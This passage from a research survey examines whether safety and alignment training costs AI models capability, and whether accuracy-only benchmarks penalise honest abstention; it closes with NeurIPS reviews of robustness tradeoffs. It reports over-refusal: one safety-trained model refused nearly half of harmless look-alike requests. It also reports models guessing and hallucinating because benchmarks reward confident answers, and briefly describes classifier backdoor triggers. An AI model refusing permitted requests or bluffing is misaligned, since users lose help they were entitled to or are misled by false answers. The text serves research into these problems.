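$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r^*(x,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\log\pi_\theta(a|x),$$

where $r^*$ is the reward for answer $a$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta(a|x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ is the original training text, and $\lambda$ determines how much that text counts. Even with four times as much original text as RLHF data, this method beat averaging only on reading comprehension. The replayed text came to about 0.03% of what the model had first learned from, so it may have contained too little of the material behind some abilities.

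Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified model in which each network relies on many weak features, any of which can fail. Averaging two networks that have learned partly different features lets the features of one compensate when those of the other fail, and the benefit is larger when the networks' tasks are similar. This fits their finding that averaging only the layers nearest the input, where different language tasks probably need similar features, raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. Choosing a separate $\alpha$ for each block of layers further improved the trade-off between the two, including on the larger Mistral-7B.

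The reward is only a prediction of what people prefer, so the curve doesn't directly show how often a mixed model would help with a dangerous request. The benchmarks also don't measure calibration, which Askell and colleagues count as part of honesty. When a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to its answers, 80% of them are correct. Researchers could plot calibration against $\alpha$ in the same way.

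### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which greatly improves their results in mathematics and science. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies how later safety training affects this ability. Its main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples of reasoning.

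Huang and colleagues compared two safety datasets by training on 1,000 examples from each for five passes. In DirectRefusal, which they created, every harmful question has the same chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the chain of thought discusses the particular request at length before the answer. They then gave each model 1,000 new harmful questions and used an automated judge to count harmful answers. AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

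| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse on all three tests than before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by seven points and only halved the rate of harmful answers. With 32 billion parameters, this model is well above the size at which Bai and colleagues stopped seeing a loss of capability, so size alone doesn't prevent careless safety training from making a model less capable.

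Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models, a DeepSeek model and LIMO, that started from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost one point, or two of GPQA's 198 questions, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues treat all these results as evidence of a tradeoff, but a reviewer would be right to call the LIMO result a defect, since the model became worse on both measures.

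The accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from refusals. A model trained to refuse 1,000 questions might also refuse some mathematics problems, and that would need a different remedy from lost reasoning ability. The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and Huang and colleagues say the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause. The experiments don't support such a strong claim, since the loss ranged from 1 to 31 points depending on the model and the data.

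### Safety examples in the model's own words

SafeChain's example reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that this was why it did so little harm to the DeepSeek model they tested. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) bases a method on that suspicion. Before safety training, the researchers ask the model to restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They keep the original text if the restatement runs past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the task instead of doing it.

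They tested the method on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, using DirectRefusal and two other safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to an average of 38.3% of prompts across three safety tests.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, restated examples | Safe responses, original examples | Safe responses, restated examples |
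|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Restating the examples recovered 30 points of reasoning accuracy with DirectRefusal and 21 with R1-ACT, but only three with STAR-1. A loss of 9 to 16 points remained in every case. With DirectRefusal, restating also lowered the share of safe responses to one set of disguised harmful requests from 98.8% to 91.2%. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning got worse as they added more of the original safety examples and better as they raised the share of restated ones, which supports their explanation. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so some of the damage may come from training for much longer than safety requires.

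Two results give reason for caution about the averages. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the 57.4% of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, and s1.1-7B, which thinks at length, may have run out of tokens. The safety tests also gave conflicting results. The model trained on R1-ACT gave safe responses 98.4% of the time on the three tests in the table, but 40% of its answers to the questions Huang and colleagues had used were harmful.

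### Eight runs, three tasks

A single training run can't show whether a small drop in capability came from safety training or from chance, and few researchers check. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, was more careful, training a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, with eight different random seeds and fixing the plan of analysis after two pilot runs, before seeing the other six results.

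The method was a form of *direct preference optimization*, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An extra term in the objective kept the preferred answers from becoming less likely. The pairs were about company filings and none involved harmful requests, so the experiment measures a side effect of preference training in general. Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each.

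| Task | Required answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date of a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 |
| JSON | A structured command to a search tool | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 |
| Router | One of five fixed labels | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 |

Yuan counted a task as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for the change lay entirely within five points of zero. Extraction passed, but JSON narrowly failed because one of its two intervals reached −5.3. A drop of 3.5 points was therefore too uncertain to count as "no loss", although many papers would have called it negligible. The average loss over the three tasks is 11 points, but no single task's loss was close to that average.

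The router results also varied widely between runs, from a loss of 17 points to a loss of 45. A paper with only one run could have reported either. Yuan suggests that the task suffered because it requires only a label, whereas most of the preferred answers in training were about 200 words long, but three tasks are too few to confirm this.

Yuan also nearly reported a loss that hadn't occurred. Partway through training, extraction accuracy seemed to have dropped to 61.6% because the model had started to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. When Yuan's scoring program treated the two as the same answer, accuracy was 98.8%.

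### Does "no tax" hold on every benchmark?

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim, that its method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The method uses reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for recognising a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering a useful alternative. The model is trained on mathematics, code and general questions at the same time.

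The central idea is to correct each training step. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning, meaning the changes to the weights that each goal calls for. If the two conflict, their inner product $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$ is negative, and the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min\big(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle\big)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

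Suppose a model has two weights, with reasoning gradient $g_r=(1,0)$ and safety gradient $g_s=(-1,2)$. Safety training would move the first weight in the opposite direction from reasoning training. The corrected safety gradient is $(0,2)$, which removes the change to the first weight and keeps the change to the second. Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected update doesn't harm the reasoning objective if the steps are small enough, and they bound the loss that larger steps can cause. The proof applies to the reasoning problems used in training, so it can't guarantee results on a separate benchmark.

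Sun and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model. The table shows how many points each model's score changed after safety training.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +3.3 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −2.0 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +0.6 | −6.0 | +1.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +6.7 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
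| MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.4 | +1.8 | −3.1 |
| Average | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The average scores barely changed, a much better result than plain fine-tuning produced in the experiments of Huang and Xie. But five of the fifteen individual scores fell. The 7B model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, and the 14B model lost three points on MMLU. The full DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from January 2025, lost 1.3 points on MMLU. Some of the gains are also fragile, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and a rise of 3.3 points is one more correct answer.

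The gradient correction seems to account for only a small part of the preserved programming ability. Without it, the 7B model scored 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, so the correction recovered about one point of the seven that the model would otherwise have lost. It helped more on MATH-500, where it added two and a half points.

The largest drawback is over-refusal, which is not in the capability table. Sun and colleagues gave the 7B model three sets of harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The model refused an average of 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. A version with extra training on harmless requests refused 22.3%, but 96% of its responses were safe, down from 99%. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match the version without the extra training, so the capability scores probably belong to that version as well. If so, the model that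 lost almost no capability also refuses nearly half of these harmless requests.

### Can alignment training raise capability?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers have been too quick to assume a loss. Its main example of alignment training that makes a model more capable is RLHF. People find GPT-4 far more useful than the version without it, and all the leading laboratories use it, including those that care little about alignment, because they would fall behind otherwise. Bai and colleagues' findings on larger models are consistent with this view, as is the improvement in coding that Askell and colleagues got from a prompt alone.

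The essay also cites OpenAI's o1 models as evidence that rewarding good reasoning improves both capability and safety. Reasoning training doesn't always make a model safer, however. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, it raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

Critics replied in the comments that the argument doesn't separate the two things raters reward in RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the gain in usefulness may come entirely from rewarding helpfulness. One commenter predicted that a model trained only to be helpful would be at least as capable, and noted that users already complain about refusals. The essay's defenders answered that RLHF changes far more than what a model refuses, and that a technique invented for safety deserves credit if it also makes models better. Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could improve AI systems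 on average even if a safe system remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. People find chatbots more useful after RLHF, but RLHF lowers OpenLLaMA-3B's scores on translation and reading comprehension. Results can differ even between two tests of the same skill, such as coding. Sun and colleagues' 7B model gained slightly on HumanEval but lost six points on LiveCodeBench.

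The measured loss depends on the comparison model. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would have to compare two models with the same training in helpfulness or reasoning, only one of which also had safety training. Sun and colleagues make this kind of comparison in their derivation, where they measure the capability lost at each training step relative to a step that trains only reasoning. Their main results, however, compare the finished model with the one they started from. The finished model was also trained on mathematics and programming, and when they left that training out, the 7B model's score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. Gains such as the 6.7 points on HumanEval may therefore come from the extra training, and could hide a loss from the safety training.

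## Do benchmarks that count only right answers penalise honest models?

A model can lose benchmark points without losing any knowledge. Suppose a model guesses at random on 20 of the 100 questions in a four-option multiple-choice test. About five of those guesses will be right. If safety training teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to those 20 questions instead, its accuracy will fall by about five points.

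OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, getting 24% right compared with 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. When the newer model did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one.

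### Why models guess

That comparison draws on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They argue that hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and persist because of how developers test models afterwards.

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can act as a judge by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate, minus some correction terms that are usually small. The judge rarely gets spelling wrong because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it does badly on any that are missing from the training text, and the model makes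 them up. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but scoring by accuracy gives developers a reason not to. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they select for guessing.

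Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards grade "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including the science test GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. A partly false answer may therefore outscore an honest "I don't know".

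*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some developers also use GSM8K for reinforcement learning. The model then earns a reward only for the right number, and nothing in its training favours declining to answer.

Unlike those benchmarks, SimpleQA has a separate grade for "not attempted". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while minimising wrong answers. Reporting only accuracy on SimpleQA leaves out how often the model answers wrongly.

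### A penalty for wrong answers

The alternative is to subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right can then expect to score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the same model would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Ordinary accuracy is the case $t=0$.

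The next table applies the rule to OpenAI's SimpleQA results, with scores per 100 questions. The last row is an imaginary model that never answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, $t=0.5$ | Score, $t=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

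o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is far ahead on both penalised scores. The order changes once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points, so o4-mini is the better model only for someone who hardly minds errors. gpt-5-thinking-mini still scores below zero at both thresholds, which means it answers too often for a user who needs at least half of its answers to be right.

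### Telling the model how wrong answers count

Neither model was told about these penalties, and a model can't adjust to an unstated threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues recommend writing the scoring rule into each question, which they call an *open rubric*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in *Nature*. They also reran the SimpleQA comparison. With the ordinary questions, the newer model (here called GPT-5-mini) got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the instructions said that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's fell to 20.2%.

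GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy therefore came from declining to guess. It also tended to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. The instruction led it to attempt about another 62% of all the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right, compared with 43% of those it had answered without the instruction.

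A second experiment tested a method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The penalised score in the table subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalised score | Penalised score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
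| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points and raised their penalised scores. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy columns would probably conclude that the method made the models worse.

Kalai and colleagues also report that with open rubrics the method helps at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they changed the method for that case. Abstaining can't help when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by one or two points. Telling the models to guess, without using the check, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46% but the other three models' by a point at most. An ordinary SimpleQA ranking therefore understates what Claude knows relative to the others.

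### Benchmarks that score abstention

Some newer benchmarks subtract points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The test's instructions tell models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to $t=0.5$.

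In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus was 36% accurate but had the best penalised score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The rankings for accuracy and penalised score still differed in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but third on the penalised score, with 20 points compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By early September, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first on the penalised score with 44 points, one more than Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

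Those figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. That is nearly three-quarters of the 33% it didn't get fully right; it abstained or answered partially on the others. For Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025, the share was about half. The leading score has risen by almost 40 points mainly because the best models know more, and the new leaders aren't necessarily better at recognising what they don't know. *PhantomBench* (2026) is consistent with this. It asks about plausible concepts that don't exist, so a model should always decline, but in many cases larger models and reasoning models declined less often than smaller general-purpose ones.

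Version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, includes AA-Omniscience as one of its ten tests. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since they doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. But the other nine tests keep their own scoring.

### Choosing the penalty

The main difficulty with penalties is that the right one depends on how people will use the model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. In one condition of *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a wrong answer loses 100 points, which raises that threshold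 to 99%. The choice of penalty can change how models rank. In the experiment with four models, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked last by accuracy but ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 when each error lost a point.

With an open rubric, researchers don't have to find one correct penalty, because they can test the same model at several. But users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* therefore doesn't mention the penalty in its prompts, so that it can measure how often the systems, as sold, abstain. A model could do well when told the penalty and still guess freely in everyday use, so the two kinds of test measure different things. Both assume that the model can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right, and alignment training can make those estimates less reliable.

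Models can also abstain too much. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed models to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped hallucinating on its 50-item test, but also abstained on 10% of the items they could have answered. On the paper's second test, of 100 questions, abstaining is always correct, so a program that always abstained would get full marks. The model with the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in September, at 1%, had only about a billion parameters. It presumably declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know, which may have been most of the test.

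A score that penalises wrong answers still combines right and wrong answers into one number. If each wrong answer loses one point, a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong scores 20, the same as a model that gets 20 right and none wrong. A student looking for ideas to check might prefer the first model, while a pharmacist might prefer the second.

Changing the scores might not change the models much, either. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in a reply to the 2025 paper that checking whether an answer is reliable takes more computation than guessing, and that companies selling to consumers have business reasons to prefer quick, confident answers. The consistency check does take more computation, since it requires two answers and a comparison for every question. Training models to abstain may take less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer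 In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards models for abstaining during reinforcement learning, and finds that a moderate reward substantially reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

### Did the model lose knowledge or decline to guess?

A reviewer who sees accuracy fall from 60% to 52% should also ask for the shares of wrong answers and abstentions. If wrong answers rose from 40% to 48%, the model has become worse at the task. If wrong answers fell to 30% and the model abstained on the other 18%, the lost right answers may now be abstentions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) follows a similar rule in its own evaluation, counting a drop in the number of questions answered as a failure only if it also reports the error rate on the questions answered.

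These shares alone can't show why accuracy fell, because a model might lose knowledge and become more cautious at the same time. A better test is to rerun the benchmark with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did. If accuracy returns to about 60%, the model has kept its knowledge. If it doesn't, the reviewer should check whether the model followed the instruction, since a model trained to refuse as heavily as those of Huang and colleagues might ignore it.

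The second run also shows whether the model was right to abstain. GPT-5-mini would have got about 9% of its declined questions right, and few users would miss those answers. A model that would have got 70% right is too cautious for most purposes, and the reviewer has a reason to object even though the model has lost no knowledge.

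## What do reviewers write about lost accuracy?

NeurIPS published the reviews of the papers it accepted in 2019 and 2020. Some of these papers proposed robustness methods that lowered clean accuracy or studied the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. Many reviewers added a note after reading the rebuttal, explaining why they had or hadn't changed their minds.

Five of the papers are useful here. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a network that lets its user choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2020) is about classifiers that learn a new category from a few labelled images. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) examines whether protecting a network from one kind of attack exposes it to another. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations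 suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) presents a defence against images that an attacker has rotated or otherwise transformed. In the fifth paper, Yang and colleagues argued that a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

The five papers received 18 reviews. Only two reviewers, both of the few-shot paper, objected that the method lowered clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. Two others complained that a paper had left the tradeoff unresolved. More reviewers (seven) questioned whether the work was new. Five papers are too few to show how common each complaint is in general.

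### A loss that makes the method less useful

A few-shot classifier might receive five labelled photographs of each new category and then have to label others from the same categories. During training, the paper's method, adversarial querying, alters the photographs the classifier has to label but not the labelled examples.

One NeurIPS reviewer noted that clean accuracy on a standard five-example test was 73.0% with ordinary training but 57.9% with adversarial querying, and asked why. Since an attacker can either alter an image or leave it alone, the reviewer suggested judging the method by the average of clean and robust accuracy. On that measure, adversarial querying scored 44.7% and ordinary training 36.5%. The reviewer accepted this as an advantage, though a smaller one than the advantage in robust accuracy alone.

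The two averages imply that robust accuracy was about 31.5% with the method and almost zero without it. On these figures, the robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 32% of the images. Weighting clean and robust accuracy equally is the same as assuming that attackers alter half the images, so the reviewer's measure favors the method, at least for a user who expects few attacks.

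Another, more negative reviewer accepted that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy but described the usual drop as small, and objected that here it was sometimes "almost 15-20%". Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had lost about eight points and Yang's about ten, so the few-shot loss was unusually large, although the usual loss was not negligible either. The authors replied with results for a more advanced few-shot learner, which lost less accuracy under their method. The reviewer thanked them but wrote that the large drop in the paper's other results "certainly diminishes the practical use" of the method.

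The same reviewer was "slightly inclined towards a rejection" and gave three further reasons: the idea was very simple, the authors hadn't explained why altering only the photographs to be labelled worked better than altering the labelled examples as well, and the results were scattered across many small tables. We can't tell from the review whether the accuracy loss alone would have been enough for the reviewer to lean towards rejection.

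A third reviewer of the paper treated lost accuracy as a finding that needed an explanation. The authors had compared their method with transfer learning, in which a network first undergoes adversarial training on other categories and then adapts to the new ones. Earlier work had found transfer learning to be a strong approach to few-shot problems, so the reviewer called its "significant reduction in natural accuracy" an interesting observation. ("Natural accuracy" is another name for clean accuracy, as is "standard accuracy".)

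The area chair addressed this objection in the meta-review of the few-shot paper. The authors had conceded that the accuracy gap was an obstacle to using the method, and pointed out that ordinary adversarial training has the same problem. The area chair thought it would be unfair to require the paper to overcome this obstacle completely, but fair to ask the authors to acknowledge and discuss the gap, especially since few-shot learning already loses accuracy from having so few labelled examples. The area chair expected them to add the discussion because they had already acted on many other suggestions, and recommended acceptance because of the paper's extensive experiments.

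The meta-review also mentions that adversarial querying had higher robust and clean accuracy than the competing defences, which were transfer learning and an earlier method called ADML. The two critical reviewers left this comparison out of their objection. The method therefore lost a lot of clean accuracy relative to an undefended classifier, but none relative to the other defences.

### Complaints that the tradeoff is still there

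Some reviewers wanted a paper to remove the tradeoff even when it had a different goal. The once-for-all paper presents a method that lets users change the balance of clean and robust accuracy without training a new network each time. One reviewer found in its plots that robust accuracy stayed about the same while clean accuracy was low, then fell suddenly once clean accuracy passed a certain level. From this the reviewer concluded that the method "did not really address the trade-off issue" and had simply combined several networks in one.

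The observation about the plots is useful to anyone who has to pick a setting, because it shows where a small gain in clean accuracy starts to bring a large loss of robustness. But a network can offer every available balance between accuracy and robustness without making either easier to achieve. The paper's subtitle, *In-Situ Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy for Free*, may have encouraged the reviewer to expect more. The method is "free" in the sense that users can choose between settings without retraining the network.

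A reviewer made a similar complaint about the work of Yang and colleagues, who argued from the distance between classes that an accurate and robust classifier could exist for standard image datasets. The reviewer found the proof interesting but thought it unfortunate that they had not proposed a way to build such a classifier, and wrote that none of the methods in their experiments was both robust and accurate. Yang and colleagues had reported that dropout narrowed the gap, but the reviewer replied, "Dropout is not a solution". The reviewer also questioned whether the claim was new, because earlier papers had shown that training on very small alterations can raise accuracy.

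A second reviewer of the paper objected to the proof. Its classifier labels an image by finding the nearest class, so using it would require all the training data. The reviewer also doubted that classes are so well separated outside curated datasets, since real photographs have poor lighting and objects that block one another. In the rebuttal, the authors explained that they meant the classifier only as theory, and the reviewer raised the score.

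The area chair judged Yang and colleagues' paper by what it claimed. In the meta-review, the chair describes the main message as the finding that robustness and accuracy do not necessarily conflict, and calls the contributions novel and solid. The chair also mentions criticism of the paper's approach to smoothness and hopes this will lead other researchers to try alternatives.

Reviewers seem to welcome a claim that robustness need not lower accuracy. The 2019 paper on transformed images included a theorem that the most robust classifier against transformations such as rotation loses no clean accuracy. One of its NeurIPS reviewers called the theorem interesting, and another wrote that the paper's findings could influence practical applications. The theorem is compatible with the losses measured elsewhere, because the usual adversarial training deals with small changes to pixels instead.

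Reviewers still had ordinary complaints about this paper, even though it had no tradeoff. The reviewer who liked the theorem found the experiments hard to follow, saw few clear lessons in the main table, and wanted results on a larger dataset such as ImageNet. Another couldn't judge the paper's originality with confidence because the submission had no reference list.

### Requests for more points and stronger attacks

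The most specific comments on tradeoffs were requests for better measurements. In a *backdoor attack*, someone tampers with the training data so that the network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. For example, a classifier might label traffic signs correctly unless a sign has a small yellow sticker, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. The paper on backdoors reported that adversarial training tends to make a network more vulnerable to these triggers. One reviewer attributed this to triggers being reliable features, which a network depends on more once it has learned to ignore unreliable ones.

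The authors had tested networks trained either normally or with full adversarial training. Another of the paper's reviewers objected that these were two extremes with nothing in between, and asked for networks with robust accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. "A curve with some reasonable resolution is needed", the reviewer wrote. With only two endpoints, a reader can't tell whether the risk of a backdoor rises steadily with robustness or appears suddenly beyond a certain level. If it appears suddenly, a developer could keep robustness just below that level and avoid most of the harm.

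The once-for-all paper had such a curve, and one of its NeurIPS reviewers liked that its plots of standard and robust accuracy "nicely summarize the big picture". Other reviewers had questions about the plots. One asked what rule users should follow to choose a setting, and suggested medical images as a test case because a doctor could decide how cautious the classifier should be. Another doubted that the few settings sampled during training could represent the whole range well.

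These two reviewers also asked about computation. One wanted to know whether the method took longer to train than ordinary adversarial training, and the other suspected that the network was several times larger than the original. Both concerns affect whether a single adjustable network is better than several separate ones, though neither is about accuracy. The first reviewer also noted that separately trained networks still did better at some settings.

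Reviewers of three of the five papers said that the attacks used for testing might be too weak. The once-for-all paper tested its network with the same attack it used for training, and a reviewer suggested training against a 10-step attack and testing against a 40-step one. The backdoor paper used 5 to 10 steps, and a reviewer recommended about 200 with several random starts. Weak attacks exaggerate the benefit a method offers in return for lost clean accuracy, and more of these reviewers doubted that benefit than objected to the loss.

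Yang and colleagues received the same criticism. Their reviewer thought they had used only a ten-step attack, but the appendix contained results for a stronger one. After reading them, the reviewer agreed that the evaluation was sound.

A missing comparison can be just as easy to fix. According to the meta-review of *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the reviewers' only criticism was that the paper didn't compare its method with the state of the art in standard adversarial training. The authors supplied the comparison in their rebuttal, and the area chair urged them to include it in the final version. The reviewers had asked for a comparison with the best robust methods, so they weren't holding the paper to the clean accuracy of an undefended network.

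### Did rebuttals change reviewers' minds?

Seven of the 18 reviews record what happened to the reviewer's score or recommendation after the rebuttal.

| Paper | Main concerns in the review | After the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Once-for-all training | Tradeoff unresolved, limited novelty, errors in equations | Raised to 6 |
| Few-shot learning | Novelty and quality of the experiments | Lowered |
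| Yang and colleagues | Unrealistic assumptions | Raised |
| Yang and colleagues | Weak discussion of generalisation | Unchanged, borderline |
| Yang and colleagues | No method both accurate and robust | Unchanged |
| Backdoor robustness | No intermediate points, weak attacks | Raised to 5, a weak reject |
| Backdoor robustness | Cause of the tradeoff unexplained | Lowered to 6, a weak accept |

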